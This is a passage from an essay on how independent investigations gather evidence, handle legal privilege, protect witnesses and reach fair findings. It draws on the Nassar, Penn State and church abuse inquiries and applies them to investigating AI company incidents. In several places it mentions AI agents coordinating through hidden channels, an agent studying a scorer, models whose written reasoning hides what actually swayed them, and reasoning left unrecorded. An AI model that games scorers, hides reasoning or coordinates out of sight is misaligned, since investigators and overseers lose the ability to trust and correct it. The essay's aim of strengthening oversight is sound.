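The investigators could not have discovered this from the Committee's archive alone. They had asked both parties to the correspondence for the same records, which is probably the easiest protection against selective disclosure. This approach even partly made up for the FBI giving them nothing. Penny's emails showed that he had discussed a job at the Olympic Committee with Jay Abbott, the head of the FBI's Indianapolis office, a few weeks after that office passed the case to Detroit. In 2021, the Justice Department's inspector general, who had access to the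 bureau's records, found that Abbott had applied for the job and then lied about it.

Organizations outside the AI company also hold records that investigators can use. A cloud provider may hold connection records, an outside tester may have reported an early warning, and the victim of an attack has its own logs. Hugging Face's records, for instance, confirmed when its attackers had stopped. However, nobody outside the company has a copy of what a model wrote while reasoning, so outside records help least with the model's reasoning, which is where AI investigations most need them.

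### Searching the archive directly

An investigator who can search the archive does not have to guess in advance which words or files will matter. Lawyers hired by the Archdiocese of Munich used its files and minutes for their January 2022 report on abuse. Former Pope Benedict XVI, who had been archbishop there, told them in writing that he had not attended a 1980 meeting about taking in a priest who had abused children, but the lawyers quoted minutes indicating that he was present. Within days, Benedict corrected his statement and blamed an editing error. A questionnaire completed by diocesan staff would probably not have exposed the contradiction.

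Direct access to records does not help if they no longer exist. In December 2017, the secretary to Michigan State's trustees sent the university's president a long email about the previous day's meetings and ended it with "I will delete this email after sending it." Forsyth found the message anyway, but thought it possible and even probable that other relevant emails had been destroyed before his investigation began. The email account of Brooke Lemmen, Nassar's friend and colleague, had also disappeared by then.

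Handwritten notes can sometimes fill such gaps. Larry Buendorf, the Olympic Committee's head of security, said he had told Blackmun about the accusations on 28 September 2015, but Blackmun did not remember the meeting. Buendorf's personal appointment book had an entry for that day about meeting Blackmun to discuss "Steve Penny & Doctor technique". Investigators who ask only for electronic files would miss this kind of evidence.

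An AI company may never create the records an investigation needs. Senator Blumenthal's office asked OpenAI whether technical changes to its Astra model would affect records of its agents' actions and reasoning. If a model does some of its reasoning without writing it down, investigators will have only its actions to go on for that part, even with full access to the company's files. Companies therefore need to decide what to record before an incident and keep those records where the agents cannot alter them.

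The strongest objection to letting investigators search a company's records directly is that it exposes people and secrets unconnected with the failure. An AI company's records include customers' conversations, passwords and methods that competitors would like to copy. These risks justify supervised rooms, isolated computers and a record of every search, but not letting the company choose the evidence, because investigators can be allowed to examine material without being allowed to publish it.

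### Subpoenas and seizure

Pennsylvania prosecutors investigated six Catholic dioceses through a grand jury, a panel of citizens that can demand documents and hear sworn evidence in private. The jury subpoenaed and reviewed about half a million pages of the dioceses' internal records. In its report, released in August 2018, the jury described credible allegations against more than 300 priests and said it had identified over 1,000 child victims from the Church's own records.

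Some of these papers came from what Church law calls the secret archive, a locked store of sensitive files to which only the bishop may hold the key. The jurors could read letters in which bishops discussed accused priests, approved transfers and chose words that disguised the reason. FBI specialists who examined much of the evidence recognised repeated methods of concealment. The jury could therefore name the officials who had made particular decisions, which Dreßing's team could not do from anonymous questionnaires. (Some of those officials disputed whether the report treated them fairly.)

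The totals from Germany and Pennsylvania are not comparable because the two inquiries covered different places and counted differently. The German study had the advantage of including every diocese in the country and calculating the share of clergy accused, while the grand jury looked for evidence of wrongdoing and did not try to measure how common it was. For determining responsibility, however, the original letters are far more useful than a larger set of anonymous data.

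A subpoena cannot recover records that have been lost or destroyed. Catholic church law requires dioceses to destroy the papers of criminal cases on moral matters once the offender has died or ten years have passed since the conviction, keeping only a summary and the judgment. The 2018 Pennsylvania grand jury on clergy sexual abuse believed that the true number of victims was in the thousands, partly because some records had been lost.

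Timing also matters. Around 11 November 2016, two Texas Rangers, who are state police officers, arrived at the Karolyis' ranch without a warrant. On Penny's instructions, an employee named Amy White asked them to leave, and they told her they would return with a search warrant. When Penny heard this, he ordered White and a colleague to find every medical form and everything with Nassar's name on it. White suggested sending the papers by courier, but Penny insisted that she carry them on her flight to Indianapolis, so she bought a large suitcase for them.

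Nobody listed what White packed. She said that she delivered the suitcase and at least one box to a colleague who was handling document requests, and that Penny took the last box from her in a corridor. The colleague learned only about a year later that there had been a second box. When Ropes & Gray asked for everything from the ranch, USA Gymnastics' lawyers said they had produced all of it. The material consisted of waivers, medical forms and lists of athletes, and none of it mentioned Nassar, although White had looked for papers with his name on them.

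The investigators never established what was in the second box. They could describe the gap because they had two witnesses, the receipt for the suitcase, and a clear account of what should have been there. Prosecutors dropped the tampering charge against Penny in 2022.

The Rangers would have done better to bring the warrant with them. Delay is also a problem after an AI incident, because a company can overwrite logs or retire a model within hours for good security reasons. An order to preserve evidence should therefore come before any discussion of who will investigate. If there are signs of tampering, investigators should copy the records before telling the company what they are looking for.

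### Two disputes over privilege

Attorney-client privilege, which exists so that people will tell their lawyers the truth, can block access even when an investigator has a subpoena. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court applied it to conversations between a company's lawyers and its ordinary employees, reasoning that lawyers cannot give good advice if they do not know what happened. The privilege protects the conversation but not the facts discussed in it, so an engineer may refuse to say what she told the company's lawyer about an alarm but must still say whether she saw it.

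Organisations often claim privilege for more than legal advice. Penny cited it as his reason for not discussing the ranch, although ordering someone to pack a suitcase is not seeking legal advice. He was also facing prosecution and had good reason to stay silent. Still, Ropes & Gray had no judge to rule on the privilege claim, so it could only report it.

Forsyth had a way to test Michigan State's claims of privilege. His team asked the university's lawyers to reconsider them, then asked the trustees to waive privilege, then offered to let a neutral third party read the disputed documents. The university refused each time, and the team finally obtained a search warrant ordering it to hand the documents to a judge.

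While opposing the warrant, the university admitted that it had withheld or redacted 7,651 documents. Its lawyers had led the investigators to believe there were about 1,500. The university released almost 1,000 of them before the judge began his review, and the judge ordered it to produce 177 more. By December 2018, it had given up or lost its claim of privilege over roughly 15% of the documents. At least some of its claims had been plainly improper. In one email the university disclosed, a vice-president told a trustee to copy in the university's lawyer to "maintain privilege", although the message asked for no legal advice.

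But the judge let most of the claims stand, and the dispute continued for another five years. The trustees agreed to release the remaining documents, about 6,000 of them, in December 2023. Michigan's attorney general, Dana Nessel, announced in September 2024 that they contained no significant new information about what the university had known of the abuse. By withholding them for years, the university had given survivors good reason to suspect that they did.

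When the Southern Baptist Convention's delegates voted for the inquiry in June 2021, they also told the Executive Committee, which runs the denomination's business between annual meetings, to waive privilege if the investigators asked. The Committee's members resisted through several meetings. Opponents of the waiver argued that it could void the Committee's insurance, invite lawsuits and put donations at risk, and that agreeing to it would breach their legal duty to protect the organisation.

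The Committee voted 44 to 31 for the waiver on 5 October. More than ten members resigned over the dispute. The Committee's president also left, and the law firm that had advised the denomination for decades withdrew.

Guidepost's May 2022 report revealed that an employee had for years kept a list of ministers accused of abuse, at the request of a senior official who was a lawyer. The list had grown to 703 people, 409 of whom Guidepost believed had been connected with the denomination at some point. Leaders had told survivors that a database of offenders would be impractical because each congregation governed itself. Guidepost found no sign that they had used their private list to check whether any of these men still worked in churches. In internal emails, senior staff and lawyers treated survivors as a legal threat, and one official called their campaign a "satanic scheme". The Committee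 published the list within days, and delegates approved the first reforms the next month.

Much of this material might have stayed secret without the waiver, because lawyers were so closely involved in the Committee's response to abuse. An organisation that asks its lawyers to manage a safety problem can end up with much of its decision-making protected by privilege. The same could happen at an AI company that asks lawyers to supervise the technical review of an incident. American courts have sometimes rejected such claims of privilege. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank in 2020 to give claimants a forensic report that its lawyers had commissioned, because the bank would have needed a similar report anyway.

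### The case for privilege

The Southern Baptist example does not prove that every organisation should waive all legal privilege. If lawyers expect outsiders to read their advice, they will put less of it in writing, and managers may stop asking for it. An engineer who suspects that a model has broken the law should be able to ask the company's lawyer without worrying that the question will appear in a public report. A good lawyer can also protect victims, for example by telling an executive to call the police immediately.

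A waiver is also hard to limit. Most federal appeals courts hold that an organisation that voluntarily gives privileged papers to the government cannot then withhold them from people who sue it. The Executive Committee's members were therefore right that cooperation could be expensive. A former president of the convention, whom Guidepost accused of sexual assault, denied the accusation and sued both Guidepost and the denomination for defamation. The denomination paid substantial legal costs in the following years.

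These objections are a better argument for a narrower waiver than for a blanket refusal. A company could disclose the legal advice it received about the failure while it was happening, but keep its discussions about defending later lawsuits private. If a federal case is under way, the judge can order that disclosure in that case does not waive the privilege elsewhere. If the company will not waive, a neutral lawyer or retired judge could read the disputed documents and decide which ones are legal advice. The company should also have to publish how many documents it has withheld, because the difference between withholding 1,500 and 7,651 is informative.

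An investigator cannot tell from outside whether withheld papers would add little, as Michigan State's did, or are damaging, as the Southern Baptists' were. The organisation knows, so it has an incentive to claim legal privilege broadly when the papers are damaging. Having a neutral person review them removes most of that advantage without exposing genuine legal advice.

### Witnesses

Ropes & Gray interviewed more than 100 people. The two sports bodies made available every current employee and board member the firm asked for, but the firm could not compel many former ones to take part. Those who declined or did not reply included Nassar, the Karolyis, Abbott, the lawyers who had advised USA Gymnastics in 2015, and Gary Warren, the other employee whom Penny had ordered to collect boxes at the ranch. Fran Sepler, who had interviewed the gymnasts for USA Gymnastics, sent a written statement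 but would not answer questions, so the investigators could not ask her about inconsistencies.

Interviews are most useful when investigators can check them against documents. Blackmun described in detail a meeting he had called in September 2015 to make sure the Committee was responding properly to the accusations. He named colleagues he said had attended or might have. The Committee's lawyers found no email, calendar entry or other trace of the meeting, and none of those colleagues remembered it. When the investigators pointed this out, Blackmun said through his lawyer that he had been mistaken. If the investigators had relied on his interview alone, they might have credited the Committee with a safety review that never took place.

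Lawyers can also affect what witnesses say. Michigan State publicly told its employees to cooperate with Forsyth, but privately insisted that its own lawyers attend their interviews. These lawyers represented the university, not the employees, and sometimes stopped them from answering by claiming privilege. Forsyth's investigators thought the purpose was to discourage candour. An employee may well need a lawyer, especially if criminal charges are possible, but that lawyer should represent only the employee. The organisation can pay for the lawyer without sending a representative to the interview.

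A non-disclosure agreement can stop a witness from speaking to investigators. The one USA Gymnastics made with an abuse survivor allowed her to speak to nobody outside the agreement except her parents, lawyers, accountants and healthcare providers. She would have had to risk a lawsuit to tell an investigator about her own abuse. An organisation that sincerely wants an investigation can solve this in a day by releasing everyone in writing from any confidentiality duty that would stop them giving evidence. If it refuses, the investigator should publish the refusal.

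People may stay silent because they fear losing their careers, even when no contract requires it. Gymnasts depended on the subjective judgment of team selectors, and one witness told Ropes & Gray that "if you speak out, you are done". Advanced AI researchers also have few possible employers. When staff criticised OpenAI's treatment of whistleblowers, the company pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). A hotline can help someone report a problem, but it cannot protect an employee whose job is to answer an investigator's questions, because the company already knows who that person is.

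### The OpenAI dismissals

About five weeks after OpenAI and its outside investigators published their reports on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and programme manager Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the outside investigation, and that both he and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own inquiry.

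CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company told Forlini that all three had engaged in a pattern of misconduct, and did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face attack. In a further statement, quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI did not publish the evidence.

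The three researchers gave a different account. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, orally but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company had accused her of reading an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her access to the mailbox for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove that access. Balesni believed that all three had lost their jobs for putting safety before the company's near-term interests. In a joint letter, all three denied leaking concerns about the Astra model to the press and any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR.

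Constantin adds that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three outside investigators. This detail could support either side. The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company. Nobody has published the chats, and some of the messages may no longer exist because they were set to disappear.

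Outsiders cannot decide who is right on this evidence. A company must be able to discipline someone who mishandles secrets, even if that person is a witness. Disappearing messages are also a poor way to conduct an investigation, whatever the reason for using them. If Blackmun's deleted email was a problem for Ropes & Gray, vanished messages between a company employee and an outside investigator are a problem too, because nobody can later check whether the employee passed on secrets or tried to influence the findings. But the company that dismissed Korbak was the subject of the investigation he had assisted, and it both made the accusation against him and ruled on it.

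Whatever OpenAI's motive, the next employee assigned to help METR will know that Korbak lost his job, that he blames his contact with METR, and that OpenAI reportedly looked at personal phones. That employee may answer only the exact question asked and leave the investigators to discover the rest. This would be a serious loss, given how forthcoming OpenAI's researchers were in August.

The three researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to stop working with METR or to restrict outside auditors' access. OpenAI had not stopped working with METR by late October, when METR published its test of OpenAI's monitoring system. This is weak evidence about future access, since the work may have been arranged before the dismissals.

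Clear rules at the start would have protected both the company and its staff. The agreement with the investigators could have named the employees who were allowed to speak to them, listed the few kinds of information that needed approval before being shared, and required everyone to use a channel that kept a permanent record. Employees would then have known what they could say. A second channel, which management could not read, would have let anyone contact the investigators privately.

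The agreement should also have restricted the company's power to punish witnesses. For a fixed period, perhaps two years, someone outside management could review the evidence before the company dismissed anyone who had substantially helped the investigators. In an urgent case, the company could suspend the person's access to its systems, while keeping them on full pay, until the reviewer had decided. If OpenAI's evidence against the three researchers is as strong as it says, such a review would have let it prove this without publishing any secrets.

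## Findings: standards of proof and fairness to those blamed

Investigators who have the evidence still have to decide what it proves. Their reports usually contain four kinds of finding, and each kind needs different evidence:

- An event finding is about what happened and when. Logs, physical traces and eyewitnesses can establish it.
- A knowledge finding is about what a particular person knew at the time. It needs evidence of what somebody told them, preferably in the original words.
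- A motive finding is about why a person acted. It needs evidence against the other explanations, since an honest mistake and a cover-up can look the same from outside.
- A culture finding is about what people in an organisation generally did or believed. It needs a fair sample of those people and some comparison with other places.

The standard of proof is how sure an investigator must be before stating something as a finding. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Most civil courts require only that a claim be more likely true than not, a standard American lawyers call the preponderance of the evidence. American courts also use a standard between the two, clear and convincing evidence, for serious civil matters such as ending a parent's rights over a child. Independent investigators usually work to the civil standard, often without saying so. Using the civil standard is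 defensible because investigators cannot imprison anyone, but their findings can end a career.

The civil standard is easy to misapply when one finding rests on another. Suppose an investigator is 80% sure that a manager received a warning, 80% sure that the manager understood it if they received it, and 80% sure that they kept quiet to protect the company if they understood it. The chance that all three are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. If the investigator is only 70% sure of each step, the chance falls to about 34%, so the accusation is more likely wrong than right even though each step looks probable.

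Fairness also requires investigators to show people any serious criticism of them before publication. British lawyers call this Maxwellisation, after the publisher Robert Maxwell, who went to court in the 1970s over a damning report by government inspectors. The practice catches errors, because the person blamed often knows of a document or explanation the investigator missed. It also takes time and gives powerful people a chance to threaten lawsuits. Investigators can limit these problems by sending each person only the passages about them, setting a deadline, and publishing the reply beside any finding they keep.

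### The Freeh investigation of Penn State

Penn State's trustees hired Louis Freeh's law firm, Freeh Sporkin & Sullivan, on 21 November 2011, seventeen days after prosecutors charged Jerry Sandusky. The team interviewed more than 430 people and analysed over 3.5 million documents and pieces of data, according to the firm's *Report of the Special Investigative Counsel* (2012). The work cost $8.3 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Penn State alumni trustees attack Freeh investigation into Jerry Sandusky scandal*. The 267-page report came out on 12 July 2012.

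Some of the Freeh report's findings about what happened improved on the official record. For example, prosecutors had dated an assault in a campus shower to March 2002, but Freeh's team established that it took place in February 2001.

The most important findings concerned four men at the university: president Graham Spanier, senior vice-president Gary Schultz, athletic director Tim Curley and head football coach Joe Paterno. In 1998, a mother told the university police that Sandusky had showered with her 11-year-old son. The district attorney brought no charges. Schultz wondered in his notes whether this was the "opening of pandora's box", and Curley wrote in an email that "Coach" was anxious for news.

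In February 2001, graduate assistant Mike McQueary told Paterno that he had seen Sandusky with a boy in the shower. Spanier, Schultz and Curley at first planned to report this to the state welfare department, among other steps. Two days later, Curley wrote that he had changed his mind "after giving it more thought and talking it over with Joe". He proposed to offer Sandusky professional help and to involve the department only if Sandusky did not cooperate. Spanier agreed, replying that the "only downside for us" was that they would be vulnerable for not having reported it if Sandusky ignored the message. Freeh found that Sandusky later abused at least two more children in the same building.

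Freeh found it "more reasonable to conclude" that all four men had repeatedly concealed facts about the abuse to avoid bad publicity, meaning more reasonable than the explanations the men had given. But a theory can be more reasonable than their explanations and still be less likely than one nobody offered him. The best direct evidence of motive came from Spanier, who told the investigators he had been concerned about public relations and "what people will think". That supports the finding about Spanier but is little evidence of Paterno's motive.

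Freeh also blamed "a culture of reverence for the football program that is ingrained at all levels". His main example was a group of janitors who kept silent in 2000 after one of them saw Sandusky assault a boy. One janitor told the investigators that the university would have closed ranks to protect football.

### The missing witnesses

Sandusky, Curley, Schultz and the university's former outside lawyer declined, on legal advice, to speak to Freeh. At the request of Pennsylvania's attorney general, Freeh did not interview McQueary or the former head of campus police. Paterno died in January 2012, two months before Freeh's team found the 2001 emails, so the investigators could not ask him what he had said to Curley.

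Freeh disclosed all this, but he drew the same conclusion about Paterno as about the three men whose emails he had. In *Remarks of Louis Freeh in Conjunction with Announcement of Publication of Report*, Freeh (2012) called Paterno's conversation with Curley the "only known, intervening factor" between the plan to report Sandusky and its reversal. The email is good evidence that they talked, but not of what Paterno advised. At Spanier's trial in 2017, Curley testified that he alone had suggested leaving out the welfare authorities, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Post verdict PSU still in shadow of scandal*. Colleagues had described Curley as intensely loyal, so his testimony does not settle what Paterno advised either.

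The trustees saw the report only when the public did. In the interview *Louis Freeh on Penn State* (Roberts, 2013), Freeh said this was meant to ensure the report's independence. It prevented the trustees from editing the report, but because nobody outside the team saw a draft, the men it blamed had no chance to answer the criticism before publication. Freeh could have sent those men the relevant passages without showing the trustees.

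### From findings to punishment in eleven days

The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which governs American college sport, announced its penalties against Penn State on 23 July 2012. They included a $60 million fine, a four-year ban on postseason games and the cancellation of every win since 1998. The NCAA did not conduct its own investigation, reasoning that a second would be redundant because the university had commissioned Freeh's report and accepted its factual findings.

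That acceptance was weaker than it sounded. *Trustee Alvin Clemens Says Penn State Should Reexamine Freeh Report* (Horne, 2013) reports a trustee's complaint that the board had never voted to accept the report or the agreement with the NCAA. Fox Sports' *Jay Paterno was right* reports that Ed Ray, who chaired the NCAA's executive committee, later admitted under oath that he had not read the report.

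The NCAA lifted Penn State's postseason ban early, on the advice of its monitor, as WILL's *NCAA Lifts Penn State's Postseason Ban, Restores Scholarships* reports. In January 2015 it settled a lawsuit involving two Pennsylvania officials, without resolving whether Freeh was right. Penn State's *Board of Trustees approves terms of proposed NCAA lawsuit settlement* (2015) records that the deal restored 112 wins and ended the remaining punitive sanctions, while the $60 million still went towards preventing child abuse and helping victims.

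Freeh is only partly to blame for this, because his task was to inform the trustees and recommend reforms. But an inference that one explanation was "more reasonable" than another became the basis for penalising a whole football programme without a hearing. Investigators can make this less likely by stating how sure they are of each finding, but a body that wants to punish someone should still test the evidence itself.

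### The Paterno family's review

Paterno's family published its reply in February 2013. The family's lawyers at King & Spalding worked with three experts, including Richard Thornburgh, a former US attorney general. They plainly wanted to clear Paterno's name, but readers can check several of their arguments against the record.

The family first objected that Freeh had not interviewed important witnesses to the 1998 events, at least 14 by its count, according to WNEP. Freeh replied that Curley and Schultz had refused numerous requests, and that Paterno had spoken to a reporter and a biographer before his death but not to Freeh's team (WBUR, *Paternos Issue Report, Challenge Freeh's Findings*). This was harsher on Paterno than Freeh's statement in July 2012 that he believed Paterno had been willing to talk but was too ill. The refusals show that Freeh was not careless, but his evidence was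 still incomplete.

The family also said that there was too little documentary evidence. Thornburgh counted about 30 documents that Freeh had relied on, including 17 emails, of which four referred to Paterno and none came from him. A change of computer system in 2004 had made most of the older emails inaccessible. The content of the emails matters more than their number, however. A handful recorded the three administrators' decision, but the emails showed only what somebody else wrote about Paterno.

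The family's third argument was that Sandusky had fooled everyone, including child-welfare professionals. This deserved more attention than Freeh gave it, because the authorities had investigated Sandusky in 1998 without charging him. Freeh replied by pointing to Paterno's grand jury testimony that McQueary had described something "of a sexual nature". That is strong evidence about what Paterno knew in 2001, but the evidence that he hid it is weaker because, as the family stressed, he passed the report on to Curley and Schultz.

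### The alumni trustees' review

Penn State's alumni elect some of its trustees, and many critics of Freeh ran for those seats. Seven alumni-elected trustees won access to his files in court and spent more than two years on a 109-page critique, which leaked in February 2019. They wanted the university to repudiate Freeh's report and recover what it had paid for it. Freeh called them "a gang of deniers", and the university's leaders stressed that the seven did not speak for the board.

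The trustees' most serious charge was that Freeh had collaborated with interested parties. They said his team had exchanged information with prosecutors, taken a list of questions from the NCAA and held weekly calls with it. Freeh had openly said he was cooperating with law enforcement and sports bodies, and an investigator who finds evidence of a crime should hand it over. But the trustees also found that, after the report came out, Freeh had written to a colleague about becoming the NCAA's "go-to investigators". Because he wrote the email after the report, it does not prove that the hope of future work influenced the findings, though the trustees said he had wanted such work even before Penn State hired him. *Statement of Louis Freeh to Philadelphia Inquirer in Response to "Leaked" Study* (Freeh, 2019) did not address the point.

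The trustees also quoted the investigators' private notes. In one, from early March 2012, an investigator wrote that there was "no smoking gun" to indicate a cover-up. Freeh replied convincingly that his team found the 2001 emails several weeks after that note was written. Another investigator had written "No evidence at all!" beside a draft passage about employees fearing for their jobs. Freeh cut the passage, which suggests that his team was checking its claims.

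In June 2012, by the trustees' account, Freeh's team discussed describing what had happened and how, but not why, because it had been unable to interview most of the main figures. Freeh wrote that the theory that the men were protecting Paterno or football, rather than the university, was "never really articulated in any evidence I have seen". This exchange is hard to reconcile with the published report, which gave a motive and also blamed reverence for football.

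The trustees said that Freeh's finding about culture relied on one of eight janitors his team interviewed and that most of the others had not feared for their jobs, according to Onward State's *Freeh Report Cherry Picked Preconceived Findings, Trustees' Leaked Report Claims* (2019). Freeh answered that a second janitor's similar fear had come out at Sandusky's trial, that he had listed culture as only one of several causes, and that he had never called it unique to Penn State. The janitors' fear may well explain their own silence, but it cannot show what people believed "at all levels" of a large university.

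A footnote in Freeh's report contains better evidence than the janitors' story, because it compares football players with everyone else. A member of the student affairs staff, whose office handled over 4,000 cases of off-campus misconduct a year, remembered only two in which someone later reduced the penalty, and both involved football players. This is one person's memory, but Freeh's team could have checked it against the disciplinary records and published the result.

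Some witnesses told the trustees that investigators had shouted and demanded particular answers. The trustees' complaints about the interviews can't be resolved because Freeh's team wrote summaries instead of making recordings. Recording the interviews and giving each witness a transcript to correct would have protected both sides.

### What the criminal cases settled

Freeh has often cited the later convictions as proof that he was right. Curley and Schultz pleaded guilty to misdemeanour child endangerment in March 2017 and testified against Spanier. A jury convicted Spanier of the same offence but acquitted him of conspiracy and a more serious endangerment charge. All three men denied that anyone had told them the encounter was sexual, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Former Penn State president guilty of 1 count of child endangerment* (2017). A federal judge later overturned Spanier's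 conviction, but an appeals court restored it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ex-Penn State president Graham Spanier's conviction is reinstated by a federal appeals* (2020). WHYY's *Judge upholds Penn St. ex-president Spanier's jail sentence* (2021) reported that he would have to go to jail.

| Freeh's finding | Kind | Position after the trials |
|---|---|---|
| Sandusky abused boys on campus | Event | Settled: a jury convicted him three weeks before Freeh's report came out |
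| The three administrators failed to protect children | Event | Largely settled by two guilty pleas and a conviction |
| They knew the 2001 encounter was sexual | Knowledge | Disputed: McQueary said he told Curley and Schultz; all three denied it |
| They kept quiet to avoid bad publicity | Motive | Not settled |
| Paterno helped to conceal the abuse | Knowledge and motive | Never tried: prosecutors did not charge him, and he had died |
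| Reverence for football contributed | Culture | No criminal court had to decide this |

Spanier's acquittal for conspiracy does not prove Freeh wrong, because the jury applied a higher standard of proof. A spokesman for the state's prosecutors made the same distinction in 2012, in a news article reproduced by the law firm Kline & Specter (2024). Freeh also quoted a juror who said afterwards that the men had been "conspiring to protect Penn State". This fits his theory about motive, but it was one juror's remark and not part of the verdict.

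Penn State could have asked a retired judge to review Freeh's files, hear from the men Freeh blamed, and decide which findings the evidence supported. Penn State Board of Trustees' *Resolution* (2014) argues against reopening the inquiry because new investigators would also lack subpoenas and the trustees had no expertise in weighing conflicting evidence. These were fair reasons for the trustees not to judge the matter themselves, but they did not rule out a review by someone else. Kenneth Frazier, who had chaired the trustees' task force, later said he did not think Freeh's inferences were as clear as some people believed.

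### The priests whom Pennsylvania could not name

Legal powers do not remove these problems. Under Pennsylvania law, a grand jury may publish criticism of people it does not charge if a judge finds that a preponderance of the evidence supports the report. The judge can choose whether to let those people attach a response. Before the 2018 grand jury report on six Catholic dioceses came out, a group of clergy objected that it would brand them as abusers or protectors of abusers without a proper hearing.

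The state's supreme court agreed. It first ordered their names hidden temporarily, then made this permanent for 11 of them in December 2018. The Pennsylvania constitution protects a person's reputation, and the majority held that a written response was not enough to protect it. The attorney general, Josh Shapiro, objected that the decision would keep predatory priests hidden. Both concerns were reasonable. The public may have lost accurate information about dangerous men, but a falsely accused priest would have had no trial at which to clear himself. Investigators can avoid this choice by holding the hearing during the investigation, while they can still change their findings.

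Peter Steinfels, a former religion correspondent for *The New York Times*, criticised a different part of the report, its introduction, in the Catholic magazine *Commonweal* in January 2019. He accepted that the report documented horrifying abuse, but he disputed the jurors' statement about the victims that "all of them were brushed aside, in every part of the state". He compared this claim with the body of the report and the dioceses' replies, and argued that it was false. He thought the jurors had ignored differences between bishops and treated about seventy years as a single period, although the Church had changed its rules substantially in 2002.

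Defenders of the report can answer that the jurors acknowledged recent changes, that the dioceses' replies rest partly on the Church's own account of itself, and that the letters the jurors quoted show real concealment. These are good reasons to accept the findings about particular bishops, but they don't justify the word "all", which a single well-handled complaint would disprove. The investigators had half a million pages of records and could have counted how many complaints in each decade led a bishop to remove the priest or call the police. That count might have been nearly as damning and much harder to dispute.

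### Findings about an AI company's staff

An investigator examining OpenAI's handling of its agents before July 2026 will have to decide what its executives knew. The Penn State case shows how hard this can be even when everyone agrees that a warning was given. McQueary testified that he told Curley and Schultz the encounter was "extremely sexual". Curley remembered hearing about "horsing around", and Spanier said that was all he heard. Someone may have softened the message or lied about it later. Similarly, an engineer at an AI company might report that agents are coordinating through a hidden channel, while an executive might hear only of unusual server traffic. The investigator should therefore publish the wording of the warning at each step, if it survives, before saying that anyone "knew".

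Investigators also need to consider who benefits from how they assign blame. A company may prefer a finding that one engineer misconfigured a test to one that executives ignored warnings. OpenAI saw six versions of its outside investigators' report, so it could have defended itself at each stage. In an inquiry into staff conduct, investigators should send criticism and the supporting evidence directly to the person criticized rather than through the company's lawyers. They can name executives who had the authority to stop the work and identify junior staff only by role.

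To support a claim that a company has a reckless culture, an investigator needs counts as well as quotations. The investigator could list every written safety warning over a year and record how many delayed a test or a launch. They could also run a confidential survey to find out how many employees feared the consequences of speaking up.

Knowing the abuse cases can bias an investigator. The alumni trustees complained that Kathleen McChesney, a leader of Freeh's team, knew the Catholic cover-ups well and had noticed similarities at Penn State before the evidence was in. Her experience was surely useful, but it may have made a cover-up seem the natural explanation. Anyone who uses these cases as a guide to investigating AI companies runs the same risk. One precaution is to write down at the start what evidence would point to an honest mistake, and then look for it.

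### Findings about a model's motives

The four kinds of finding also apply to AI models, with some changes. Investigators can use logs to establish which commands an agent ran. Whether the agent knew that an action was forbidden depends partly on whether the rule appeared in its instructions or in something else it had read. The equivalent of a culture finding is a claim about how a model generally behaves. To support such a claim, investigators need a fair sample of the model's ordinary work, not just a few alarming transcripts.

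Motive is the most difficult to establish, because a model's written reasoning is not a reliable account of why it acted. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that a hint, such as examples in which the right answer was always option A, could sway models, which then explained their choices without mentioning it. An agent's statement that it wanted to study a scorer is therefore evidence about its motive, as Curley's email was about his, but it may leave out the real cause.

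If the company gives investigators access to the model, they can repeat the incident under changed conditions. Freeh had no such option, since he could not rerun February 2001 to see whether Curley would have reported Sandusky without talking to Paterno. If AI investigators have not run such a test, they should report what the agent did and wrote, and call any motive an inference.

A careless finding about a model's motives can be unfair to people. A finding that "the model went rogue" may excuse the managers who gave it internet access and ignored alarms, while a finding that "the engineers set it an impossible task" may blame staff for behaviour that nobody could have predicted. Any finding about why a model acted should therefore come with a separate one about who could have stopped it and what they knew at the time.

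## Publication: who controls the report

The public can learn nothing from a careful and fair investigation, because someone other than the investigators decides what happens to the report. This control consists of four powers, and an organisation may need only one of them to defeat a sound inquiry.

| Power | How it can defeat an inquiry | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether anyone writes a report | A few people hear the findings, and nobody can check or release them later | Terms of reference that require a written report |
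| See the report first | The organisation can cancel publication or prepare its defence before anyone else knows the findings | Release to the organisation and the public on the same day |
| Remove text | Conclusions lose their evidence, or the whole report disappears | A public list of what is missing, and someone outside the organisation to rule on it |
| Summarise the report for the public | Readers learn the convenient findings and cannot see what the summary omits | A summary written by the investigator |

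AI companies mostly hold all four. In early September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had been involved in an incident on a German wiki and promised a framework within weeks for disclosing such events. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, reported that the European code of practice OpenAI has signed sets reporting deadlines, but not for this kind of event. A month later, Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concluded that AI labs alone still decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

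### Reviews with no written report

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days the company agreed to take him back. A special committee of the new board then hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened. The firm conducted dozens of interviews and examined more than 30,000 documents. On 8 March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of the findings and announced that Altman would rejoin the board.

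In the summary, OpenAI attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, security or finances. It said the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) reported that the lawyers also faulted the old board for giving Altman no chance to answer its concerns.

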